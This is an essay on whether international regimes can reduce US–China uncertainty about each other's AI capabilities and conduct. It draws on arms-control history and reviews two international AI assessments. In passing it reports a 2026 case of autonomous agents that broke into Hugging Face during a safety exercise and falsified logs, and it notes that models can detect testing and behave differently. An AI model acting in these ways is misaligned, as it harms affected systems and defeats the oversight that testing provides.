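# Reducing Uncertainty About Rival States' AI Capabilities and Conduct Through Institutions

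## What does it mean to say that institutions reduce uncertainty between rival states?

An international regime is a set of agreed rules, procedures and bodies through which states handle an issue, with or without a treaty. Institutionalism, a school of international relations, holds that regimes are valuable largely because they let states see more of one another's behaviour, and so make and keep agreements that suspicion would otherwise block. Scholars developed this idea by studying subjects such as trade, money and oil. Advanced artificial intelligence is a harder case because the two leading powers, the United States and China, compete over it and keep much of their work on it secret.

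In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel to report AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the two announcements, which match almost word for word except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". A few days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the world's top two AI powers, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). In November he echoed institutionalist theory when he said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

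*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. If the channel opens and Beijing sends Washington a message, what the Americans learn from it will depend on who wrote it, what else the writer might have written, and whether anyone can check it.

### Why deals fail between states that want them

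*After Hegemony* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Keohane, is the standard statement of the informational argument. Keohane wanted to explain why states cooperate when no world government makes them, and why they often fail to cooperate even when they share an interest in doing so. He drew on economics, where Ronald Coase had argued that parties who harm one another can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if the law settles who is liable, information is perfect and bargaining costs nothing. World politics meets none of these conditions. Keohane reasoned that if their absence stops states from reaching good bargains, then international regimes are useful insofar as they supply some of what is missing.

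The most important missing piece here is information, particularly when it is asymmetric, meaning that one party knows something relevant that the other does not. Keohane borrowed George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and a bad one $4,000, and buyers cannot tell them apart. If half the cars are good, a sensible buyer offers about $7,000. The owner of a good car, who would have sold for $9,000, keeps it. Only bad cars remain on the market, and sales of good cars that would have benefited both buyer and seller don't happen.

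The same thing can happen between governments. Suppose the US and Chinese governments would each rather see both sides hold back from some dangerous kind of AI experiment than see both race through it. Each knows whether it would comply with an agreement to hold back, but can't tell whether the other would comply or would sign and carry on in secret. Each therefore discounts the other's promise, perhaps so heavily that even a government that would have complied can't get an agreement.

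Keohane also described two related problems. A partner may behave differently once an agreement protects it and nobody is watching (economists call this moral hazard), or it may promise in good faith something it then cannot deliver. The second problem deserves more attention than it gets in discussions of AI, because most of the people developing AI work for companies rather than governments.

Keohane argues that regimes reduce uncertainty in several ways. Agreed rules give governments a shared standard for judging conduct, which makes it easier to tell a breach from a difference of opinion. Monitoring makes some breaches visible. Repeated dealings across many issues give each government a reputation that it would be sorry to lose. Regular contact between working-level officials lets each side learn how the other makes decisions, which is often more useful than another communiqué. None of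 this requires a central enforcer, but it does require good information, because governments that receive many statements they cannot trust remain as uncertain as before.

*The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) argues that governments that shield their decision-making from outsiders have more trouble in regimes than open governments, even disorderly ones, because potential partners discount what they cannot inspect. Secrecy protects a state's plans but also makes its honest statements less believable. This clearly applies to China's political system, and also to a secretive American AI company.

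### Why a rival's word is weak evidence

If both sides would gain from the deal, why don't they simply tell each other the truth, without an institution?

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is still the best-known answer. Fearon wanted to explain why rational states ever fight. War destroys things, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement a war would produce. In a hypothetical example, two states dispute a territory worth 100. State A would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each side. A can then expect 50 from war (60 minus 10) and B can expect 30 (40 minus 10). Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting does.

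Now suppose that A knows its own strength but B does not, and B thinks A would win only 30% of the time. B therefore expects 60 from war and will concede at most 40, but A will not take less than 50. There is no longer a deal that both would accept, even though A's actual strength is the same as before.

A could tell B how strong it is, but Fearon points out that a weak A would also claim to be strong, since a successful bluff wins a better share. Game Theory 101's *How does incomplete information cause war?* says that bluffing "prevents talk from communicating anything meaningful". This is slightly overstated, since talk keeps some value wherever bluffers are rare or lying hurts the liar, but the mechanism is right. Ignorance causes the failure only when combined with a motive to mislead.

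Sometimes a state cannot prove the truth to a rival without endangering its own security, even when it wants to. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japanese planners thought they had about an even chance of winning, while Russian leaders thought Japan's chances were far lower. Japan had little to gain by announcing its own estimate, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have ruined the plan. Any scheme for openness about AI faces a version of this transparency-security trade-off, because the evidence that reassures a rival may also strengthen it militarily.

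A government might exaggerate what its AI systems can do, to deter a rival or win better terms in negotiations. It might also understate their capabilities, to avoid provoking tighter controls on chip exports or a crash programme by the rival. Because a government could have reason to mislead in either direction, its rival has to guess which way the claims are biased before it can correct for the bias.

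Fearon identified a second mechanism, the commitment problem, which better information does not remove. Both sides know all the relevant facts but still cannot agree, because they can foresee that one of them will have good reason to break the deal later. He classed preventive war as a commitment problem because a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both mechanisms to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and concludes that the commitment problem is the more dangerous of the two. If that is right, an institution could give each state complete information about the other and still leave the larger danger in place. Information would still help if it revealed a breach early enough for the other side to respond, which is why arms-control negotiators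 care so much about warning time.

### Mearsheimer's objection

John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, attacked the whole institutionalist programme in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (winter 1994–95). Realists hold that power and fear, more than rules, govern what states do. Mearsheimer argued that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power among the states that set them up, and have little effect of their own. He thought institutionalists had focused on cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation and neglected relative gains. A state may refuse a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits its rival more, because the rival can turn the difference into military advantage. He also argued that in security matters, being cheated once may be fatal. Because a state cannot be sure of another's intentions, which can change overnight, he thought it has to prepare for the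 worst whatever any institution reports.

Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in 1995 with *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*. They accepted that states create institutions for reasons of power and interest, but argued that these institutions can still affect what happens next. It would be odd for governments to spend so much money and effort on organisations such as NATO if the organisations did nothing. They also argued that concern about relative gains makes institutions more useful, because states that worry about who gains more place a higher value on reliable information about how the gains are distributed, which institutions can supply. They saw no reason why information should matter in trade but not in security, where mistakes do more harm.

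The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Mearsheimer is most persuasive about intentions, since no inspector can certify what a government will want in five years, while Keohane and Martin are most persuasive about things that exist now and that someone could in principle observe. Mearsheimer also has a point that applies to AI channels, which is that states tend to build institutions where they already expect to get along. The existence of a channel, or calm relations while it operates, is therefore poor evidence that it has done anything, and any assessment has to rely on what passed through it.

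### What the uncertainty is about

"Uncertainty about a rival's AI" covers several different things, and a channel that helps with one may be useless for another.

Capabilities are what a state's AI systems can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software or speeding up the design of the next generation of systems. Conduct is what the state and its developers are doing with them, including which systems they are training, where they are using them, and whether they have had an accident and hidden it. Intentions are what the state plans to do. The rival knows more about all three than the observer does, at least in principle. Fearon's problem therefore applies, since the rival could share what it knows but may prefer not to.

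Rivals also share an uncertainty about the technology itself. Nobody fully understands how current AI systems will behave in new circumstances, not even the people who build them. VOA recounts a case from 2026 in which nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. No American official had secretly forecast the event, so there was no warning to pass to Beijing over a hotline. Reducing this kind of uncertainty takes research, and two rivals may both gain by pooling results, since neither gives up a lead it already has. That holds only until one of them discovers something about the technology first and so has private information.

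A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and its maker is a frontier developer. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so a foreign laboratory with the hardware can run and test it. A closed model is available only through its developer. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards at release.

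The terms matter because they identify what a rival can find out alone. Without a treaty, Chinese engineers can read an American system card, and American engineers can download a Chinese open-weight model. On their own, however, they cannot examine a model that a developer in the other country has built but not released.

### Four questions for any channel

Here, a channel is any standing arrangement through which information about AI passes between states, such as a scientific report, a joint test, a pledge to report or a hotline. The answers to four questions indicate how much a receiving state can learn from a channel.

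1. Who produces the information: the rival government, a company under its laws, an outside body, or the receiver's own staff?
2. Could the sender have said something else? A message that every kind of sender would send carries no news.
3. Can the receiver check it?
4. Did the receiver already know it, from published work, from its own tests or from its spies?

A channel can be useful even when both sides already know the information it carries. Two governments may each know that AI agents can escape a test environment, but be unsure whether the other takes this seriously. A joint statement makes the fact common knowledge, which means that every party knows it and knows that the others know it. This can be enough to start a negotiation. Officials who announce "transparency" seldom say whether they mean creating common knowledge or sharing new information.

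Some arithmetic shows how far apart a weak channel and a strong one can be. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that American analysts put the chance that China has an undisclosed model far ahead of its public ones at 30%. Beijing denies it. A government with nothing to hide would certainly issue that denial, and so, the analysts reckon, would 90% of governments that were concealing such a model. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new estimate:

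(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 1.00) = 0.27 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 28%

The denial has changed the analysts' estimate by about two percentage points. An admission would have settled the matter, since no innocent government would make one, but governments that are concealing something rarely admit it.

Replace the denial with a test, perhaps an inspection of large computing sites, that would expose 70% of concealers and never accuses an innocent state. It finds nothing. Only 30% of concealers would have come through it clean, so the sum becomes:

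(0.30 × 0.30) ÷ (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 1.00) = 0.09 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 11%

The same reassuring message, "there is no such model", now shifts the estimate by about nineteen points. The difference comes entirely from how hard it would have been for a state hiding a model to produce that message.

Small changes to the example can undo the gain. If Beijing chooses which sites the inspectors visit, the test might catch only 10% of concealers. A clean result would then leave the estimate at 28%, the same as the bare denial did. If the analysts' own intelligence had already brought the chance of concealment down to 5%, they would learn little from even the good test, because a clean result would only lower that chance to about 1.6%.

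## How well did information-sharing regimes work between rivals before AI?

Rival states have exchanged information about weapons for decades. Some arrangements provided little more than a denial, while others were hard for a cheating government to evade.

### How regimes get their information

A regime can collect information in four main ways. Its members can report on themselves, inspectors can visit, third parties such as companies or campaign groups can pass on what they notice, and scientists from rival states can gather and analyse data together. Self-reporting is the most common because it is the cheapest.

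Ronald Mitchell's *Sources of Transparency* (1998) examines why some of these systems get good data and others don't. Much depends on how the regime uses the data. Governments will usually help to measure a shared problem, such as how much oil is in the sea, because reporting honestly does them little harm. If the regime uses the reports to catch offenders, the offenders have the strongest reason to leave things out. A government can also fail to report because it lacks the capacity, for example when no official has the job of collecting the data.

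Mitchell's research on oil pollution from ships describes one reporting system that worked poorly and one that worked well. The main international convention asked governments for annual reports on how they enforced it, and many never sent one. Under a 1982 agreement, a group of European port authorities entered their ship inspections in a shared computer system and kept it up to date, because each port used the others' entries to decide which arriving ships to inspect. This daily need for the data could explain the better reporting even if port officials were no more honest than diplomats.

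Some regimes send inspectors, while others rely on information sent to them. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, attributes the difference to whether the victims of a breach can easily detect it and whether their own governments want to protect them. An exporter facing an illegal tariff notices at once and complains to a government that is usually willing to help, so the World Trade Organization can rely on complaints. Victims of human rights abuses notice too, but the government that should speak for them is often the abuser, and most human rights bodies do little more than collect governments' own reports. A secret nuclear weapons program may have no victims until very late, so the nuclear regime uses inspections. Dai warns reformers against copying one regime's methods into another where the incentives differ.

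On this view AI is a mixed case. If foreign AI agents hack a company, the company will probably notice and may complain, but outsiders are unlikely to notice a dangerous model that its developer hasn't released.

### The biological weapons returns

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", as quoted in a United Nations history of the scheme. According to *Confidence Building Measures*, guidance from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), each government should report by 15 April on the previous year, including its research centres, laboratories and biological defence research.

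Many governments don't file their yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention. Ralf Trapp, writing for the BioWeapons Prevention Project in 2011, counted 30 returns in 1987 and 71 in 2010. The convention had a little over 100 members in 1987 and 163 in 2010, so the share filing rose from under a third to about 44%. Some of the missing governments may be hiding something, but Minor (2016), in *Patterns in participation*, found that poorer countries were less likely to meet their reporting duties under a range of weapons agreements, which suggests that many lack the staff.

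The worst failure involved the Soviet Union, which did file returns. From 1987 its returns described public health, vaccine and defensive work, and disclosed no offensive programme. In fact, it had a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and worked with anthrax, plague and smallpox. At the centre of the programme was Biopreparat, officially a civilian biotechnology organisation. Western governments learned much of the truth from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. Russia declared the past offensive programme in 1992, after members had added a section on past programmes to the form, but British and American officials considered even that account incomplete.

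The Soviet returns were therefore about as informative as a bare denial. They gave others a written official account to compare with the defector's story, but the new information came from the defector.

The Biological Weapons Convention's information-sharing scheme might have worked better if someone had checked the returns. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, list a lack of analysis among the scheme's main weaknesses, along with low participation, doubts about accuracy and restrictions on who may read the returns. Another contributor to the BioWeapons Prevention Project proposed that members review the returns together at their annual meetings, reasoning that governments take more care over a document that others will read.

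Filing every year doesn't remove suspicion either. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China has done so since 1989. The US State Department has accepted this in its annual compliance reports, but has complained that the filings have never acknowledged the offensive programme that the United States believes China once had. If China never had such a programme, it is hard to see how its filings could prove that.

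### The arms register

In 1991, after a war against Iraq, which foreign suppliers had heavily armed, the UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms. Governments report their yearly exports and imports of seven kinds of heavy weapon, from tanks to missiles. The register has a great advantage over the biological returns because two governments can report each sale. If one reports exporting twenty tanks and the buyer reports importing none, anyone can see the mismatch.

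Participation peaked at 126 governments for 2001, roughly two-thirds of the UN's members. The United Nations (2024) later put the share at 37%, or about 71 governments, in a report on its disarmament work. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says in *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* that many governments have weak or no procedures for collecting the data, but questions whether technical help alone would bring them back.

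The register also leaves out many weapons, because states are expected to report only transfers between countries, such as imported tanks. Reporting weapons they buy from their own factories is optional. This suits the largest military powers, including the United States and China, whose arsenals matter most to each other.

Politics has also disrupted reporting. China stopped reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its own arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed about a decade later. The National Association for Gun Rights, a campaign group that welcomed the decision, states in *United States Withdraws from United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* that the United States has more recently left the register. Other governments have kept reporting but limited who can see their reports. Stimson Center (2025) researchers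 studying reports under the related Arms Trade Treaty had to leave out those that governments had shared only with the treaty's secretariat and other members.

### Iraq and the undeclared buildings

The nuclear regime looks much tougher. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Before 1991, the inspectors in practice focused on what a state had declared, measuring the fuel at listed sites and confirming that none was missing.

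Inspectors checked the declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, about twice a year and correctly found it in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, both elsewhere at Tuwaitha and at undeclared sites. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its government also began a crash effort to extract bomb material from the declared reactor fuel before the inspectors could discover the loss.

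American intelligence did little better. According to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study commissioned by the US Air Force, war planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the 1991 bombing campaign began. UN inspectors given sweeping powers after Iraq's defeat later identified more than twenty. Earlier inspections, though honest, had covered the wrong buildings and created a false sense of security, which the world's best-funded intelligence services had not corrected.

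The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which each state may accept or refuse. States that accept it must declare much more, including research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit other places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if the building is on a site where they are already working. They can also take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

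Swabs had already proved useful in North Korea. In 1992 its government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. Swabs help because a state can leave a building off a list far more easily than it can clean every surface inside.

The IAEA runs the world's most developed inspection system, but it has two limits that matter for any proposed "IAEA for AI". First, a state can stop following the stronger rules, as Iran did when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. Second, the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the United States and China, accept inspections only at civilian facilities that they choose to offer, and the system has never given either country access to the other's weapons programme.

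### Why secrecy can help an institution learn

In early 1993 the United States gave the IAEA spy satellite pictures of suspected nuclear waste sites that North Korea had concealed, and the agency showed them to its governing board. Governments often hesitate to share such intelligence, even when they want to expose a violation, because they fear it could reveal how they found out and lead the target to plug the leak or find the informant.

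Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that an international body can ease this problem if it can analyse sensitive intelligence and act on it without spreading it widely. They gathered data on the intelligence that states disclosed to the IAEA and found that, after the agency improved its protection of secrets, states shared more and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. But the Cold War also ended and inspection rules became tougher in those years, among other changes, so I put more weight on the rise in sharing than on the fall in suspected facilities.

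Their book, *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), extends the argument to war crimes, trade disputes and foreign investment. It challenges the usual institutionalist assumption that more openness means more information, because a body that publishes everything it receives may receive very little.

Whoever supplies intelligence to an institution may gain influence over it, and the intelligence may be wrong. In March 2003 the IAEA announced that documents the United States had given it, which described an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, were forgeries. To its credit, the agency had checked what a powerful member gave it. The UN's special commission for disarming Iraq fared worse. In 1999 the press reported that American intelligence had used the commission's inspections to spy on the Iraqi government, and the reports badly damaged the commission's standing.

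The difficulty is even greater for the United States and China. Most successful nuclear cases involved a powerful state informing on a weaker one. A joint AI body would have to persuade each power to give it secrets about the other while both sat on its board.

### Twenty years of joint seismology

Seismometers thousands of kilometres away can record an underground nuclear explosion, but a small explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake. A one-kiloton explosion in hard rock registers at about magnitude 4, and thousands of earthquakes of that size happen every year. Richards and Zavales's *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* explains that the main technical problems were already apparent by 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a treaty that left underground testing legal because they could not agree on how many inspections a full ban would need.

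In July 1976 the disarmament committee in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data. Governments were far from banning underground tests, but the scientists kept meeting. A progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986), the committee's successor, covers the group's 21st session. By August 1991 the group had reached its 32nd, meeting about twice a year. Ola Dahlman of Sweden chaired both sessions. Frode Ringdal, co-author of *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of Norway's seismic research centre, was the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years of its existence.

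*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) places the group's three large trials in the longer history of the test ban. In the first, in 1984, participating countries mostly exchanged measurements they had read off their own instruments. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged the recorded waveforms, which experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington processed. This was a big step because a scientist with the waveform doesn't have to trust anyone else's reading of it. The third trial began full operation in January 1995 and became the basis for the seismic part of the treaty's monitoring system.

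By then governments were negotiating a complete ban. Their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduced, required them to take the group's work into account. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the Geneva conference failed to reach the unanimity its rules required, and that the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by vote on 10 September 1996. Thirty years later the treaty has still not entered into force, but its monitoring network is running and detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

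The end of the Cold War did more than the scientists' work to start formal treaty negotiations, which began after the scientists had been meeting for more than seventeen years. But because of that work, the negotiators started with a tested design and a group of people from rival countries who had worked on it together for years.

The seismologists also had an easier job than most. Their recordings showed how the ground had moved but revealed little about how anyone's bombs worked. A false reading from one station would conflict with readings from nearby stations. And much of their research was about rocks and earthquakes, which neither side fully understood. Research on how AI models fail may be similar, unlike research on how to build better ones.

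### When the truth calmed rivals and when it didn't

All of this assumes that accurate information promotes peace. *Promoting Peace with Information* (Lindley 2006) tested that assumption on the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe and on UN peacekeeping missions in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia. It found that transparency sometimes promoted peace, sometimes failed to and sometimes made matters worse.

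The UN's information campaign in Cambodia was a success. Before the election that followed the country's 1991 peace agreement, rumours spread that the pencils in the voting booths contained radio beacons that would transmit each person's vote to satellites. The UN responded with radio broadcasts and other voter education, and turnout reached 90%. The fears were false, people had few other sources of information, and the UN could reach them.

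In the Golan Heights, UN inspectors checked Israeli and Syrian forces on either side of a buffer zone, but they could add much less information. Both armies watched each other closely, and Israel's own intelligence was far better than anything the UN could provide. The inspections may have been useful reassurance, but Israel learned little from them. American and Chinese intelligence agencies are likely to be more like the Israeli army than like Cambodian voters in how much they already know.

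Information can also work by frightening people. When the great powers met in Vienna in the winter of 1814–15, Russia backed Prussia's claim to Saxony and talk of war spread. On 3 January 1815, Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty to oppose them. The British envoy, Lord Castlereagh, told the tsar about it the next day. Russia then made Prussia back down, and the crisis soon ended. Lindley points out that the news made a threat believable by showing Russia and Prussia the opposition they faced, rather than calming anyone's fears.

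That is still a gain for peace, though not the one people usually have in mind when they call for openness. If a rival really does have hostile plans or a lead, accurate information will confirm the fear. The case for transparency is strongest when both sides are more frightened than the facts justify, but nobody can be sure beforehand that they are.

### Conditions to check against AI

The successes and failures differ in five ways that an observer can look for in any AI channel.

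1. **Accurate reporters get something they need.** European ports kept good records because they used them. An AI channel should offer governments or developers something, such as early warning of a dangerous flaw, that they would lose by filing careless reports.
2. **The reporting state doesn't decide where others look.** Iraq passed inspections of the sites it had declared. For AI, check who chooses the models for testing, and whether anyone can ask about a model that is not on the list.
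3. **The activity leaves traces that its owner can't control.** Seismic waves cross borders, and an arms sale leaves a record with the buyer. Large data centres use a lot of power and chips, but those traces say little about what the computers are doing.
4. **An honest answer doesn't give away an advantage.** Seismic recordings met this condition. A full account of how a developer tests a model for cyberattacks might not.
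5. **Somebody reads the reports, asks questions and can keep a secret.** The biological returns mostly lacked such a reader. An AI channel needs named staff with the skill to spot an omission, the right to pursue it, and enough trust from both governments to handle what they find.

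## What do shared scientific assessments of AI tell rival states about each other?

The two main international assessments of AI mostly pool research that anyone can already read, whereas the seismologists who met in Geneva for twenty years pooled recordings from their own countries' instruments. One assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. The other comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of forty scientists who published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The Chinese government supports both assessments and the American government now supports neither, though many Americans help to write them.

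### How the Safety Report is made

World leaders at Bletchley wanted a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, and the British government commissioned a report to provide it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, two short updates followed that autumn, and the second edition came out in February 2026. According to IISD, a think tank that follows international negotiations, the report's secretariat is part of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

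More than thirty writers, working under Bengio, drafted the second edition from existing research (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft for review to a group of senior researchers, representatives of companies and civil society groups, and experts nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate" and had full discretion over the text.

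Governments can therefore comment on the Safety Report but do not approve it. Their nominees give "technical feedback only", and some of them work for the state. Australia's was a research director at the national science agency, as Australia's Department of Industry notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Governments have much tighter control over climate assessments. They go through the summary of each major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. This is slow and often bad-tempered, but it produces a text that every government has accepted, whereas neither the United States nor China has to accept any of the Safety Report.

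The second edition covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. It drops topics that the first edition covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright. Its evidence includes academic papers, forecasts and AI companies' own accounts of how people misuse their products. It makes no policy recommendations.

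Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, so it did not nominate one.

The contributor lists in Bengio and colleagues show that this withdrawal changed little. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT helped write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. China's contributors included its government's nominee, two Tsinghua University professors who served as senior advisers, and a member of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, who joined the writing group, but no Chinese AI developer is listed among the industry reviewers. Companies hold most of the private information about frontier models, so the report probably had better access to what American developers know than to what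 Chinese developers know, even though the Chinese government took part and the American government did not.

### How the UN panel is made

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel is to write one summary report a year, plus briefs on particular topics, by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The reports should be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do, and they exclude military AI.

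The Secretary-General held an open call for candidates to the panel, and governments could put people forward. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, the Inquirer reported. The Secretary-General then recommended forty people, with no more than two of the same nationality, and the General Assembly appointed all of them for three years. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany.

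In February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the list of appointees to the United Nations' artificial intelligence panel, which the General Assembly might normally have approved without fuss, and then voted against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 to 2. Paraguay also voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to Newsday.

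The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained about how the UN had chosen the members. The panel had not yet produced any scientific work, so none of her objections concerned its science. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, who it said helped run a state-owned bank. China's delegate asked the panel to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue".

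The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and had about three months to write their report. They held one three-day meeting in person, in Madrid, and more than sixty online. Each has promised not to take instructions from any government. The General Assembly can question the co-chairs up to twice a year, but the members alone decide what goes into the report. The panel says that the text reflects a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. It also calls the members' agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". Neither phrase explains how the panel settles serious disagreements. Britain's delegate had urged it in February to explain this publicly.

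The two assessments are not independent of each other. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Two other panel members were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for its claim that outsiders must largely take developers' word that their models are safe.

### Where the 75% and 15% come from

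The UN panel makes some direct comparisons between the United States and China. For example, according to its summary, the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Computing power limits how large a model a country's developers can train and how many copies they can run, so a rival would want to know it.

The panel took this figure from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), not from any government. The researchers worked at Georgetown University and two research organisations, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They built their dataset from public sources such as company announcements, an existing ranking of supercomputers and many web searches. A language model extracted about 2,500 possible machines from more than 20,000 web pages, and people then checked them. Two Chinese-language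 analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. Some of the underlying facts came from governments, which had openly published them about their own machines.

The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. "Top 500" is therefore misleading, and the panel uses the more careful "largest-known" in its main text. Coverage also varies widely between companies, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues still think the national shares are about right, based on a comparison with other data.

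Uneven coverage could greatly change the estimate of each country's share. Suppose, for illustration, that the researchers found 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese capacity and 15% of everyone else's. Dividing each share of the dataset by its coverage gives relative capacities of 375 for the United States (75 ÷ 0.20), 150 for China (15 ÷ 0.10) and about 67 for the rest of the world (10 ÷ 0.15). China's true share would then be about 25% and America's about 63%. The United States would still lead China, but by two and a half to one instead of five to one.

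The evidence is also hardest to check for China. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines to the main public ranking in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions, though Pilz, Rahman and colleagues don't think this secrecy reduced the coverage of the dataset they describe in *GPU Clusters*. The public version of the dataset leaves out the names of Chinese systems and rounds their specifications. The researchers also withheld their method for finding Chinese machines from the published paper, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had later lost their content or begun hosting malware. Governments that share satellite pictures with nuclear inspectors also risk making further evidence harder to collect by revealing what they have.

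The figure was also more than a year old when the panel reported. It describes March 2025, and the paper that contained it appeared in April 2025. By April 2026, Epoch AI, which hosts the dataset, had marked it as out of date and was directing readers to a newer database that uses satellite analysis.

An American official who read the panel's report in July 2026 could have found the same number in a free paper fifteen months earlier. A Chinese official already has better data on China's own machines, but might learn from the report how much of China's capacity outsiders can see. If the published share is too low, China's concealment is working. Knowing this is useful to Beijing, but it doesn't make either government less uncertain about the other.

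### The case that rivals learn nothing new

The origin of the 75% figure supports the sceptical view of these assessments. Both groups of authors summarise existing research, and neither can inspect a laboratory, question an official or make a company hand over test results. Anything a state has hidden won't appear in the literature they read. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI itself says that even governments' experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share.

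The assessments also cover the technology more than any government. The UN panel does include other national comparisons. For example, it cites a public Stanford University index that counted 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. These counts are a rough measure of capabilities, and a state can learn little from them about a rival's conduct and nothing about its intentions.

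When evidence about a state's conduct does exist, a body that serves 193 governments has reason to present it tactfully. In its discussion of open models, the panel cites Anthropic's 2025 account of an espionage campaign in which hackers used AI for much of the work. Anthropic blamed a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, but the panel uses the account to support a general sentence about malware that names no country. Readers who follow the reference still have to rely on Anthropic's word.

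For most governments, this objection is too harsh. The panel says that 118 countries, mainly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and that even most rich governments lack the technical staff to keep up. A free and competent summary could teach their officials a great deal. The United States and China need it least, because they have the most AI researchers and the largest intelligence services.

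Even the American and Chinese governments are uncertain about how AI systems will behave, and a good scientific synthesis can reduce that uncertainty. Both assessments warn that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A Chinese regulator who had trusted a test that found no problems might reconsider after reading this. She would learn about a weakness in her own country's tests but nothing about what the Americans are building.

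### Why repeating a known fact can still matter

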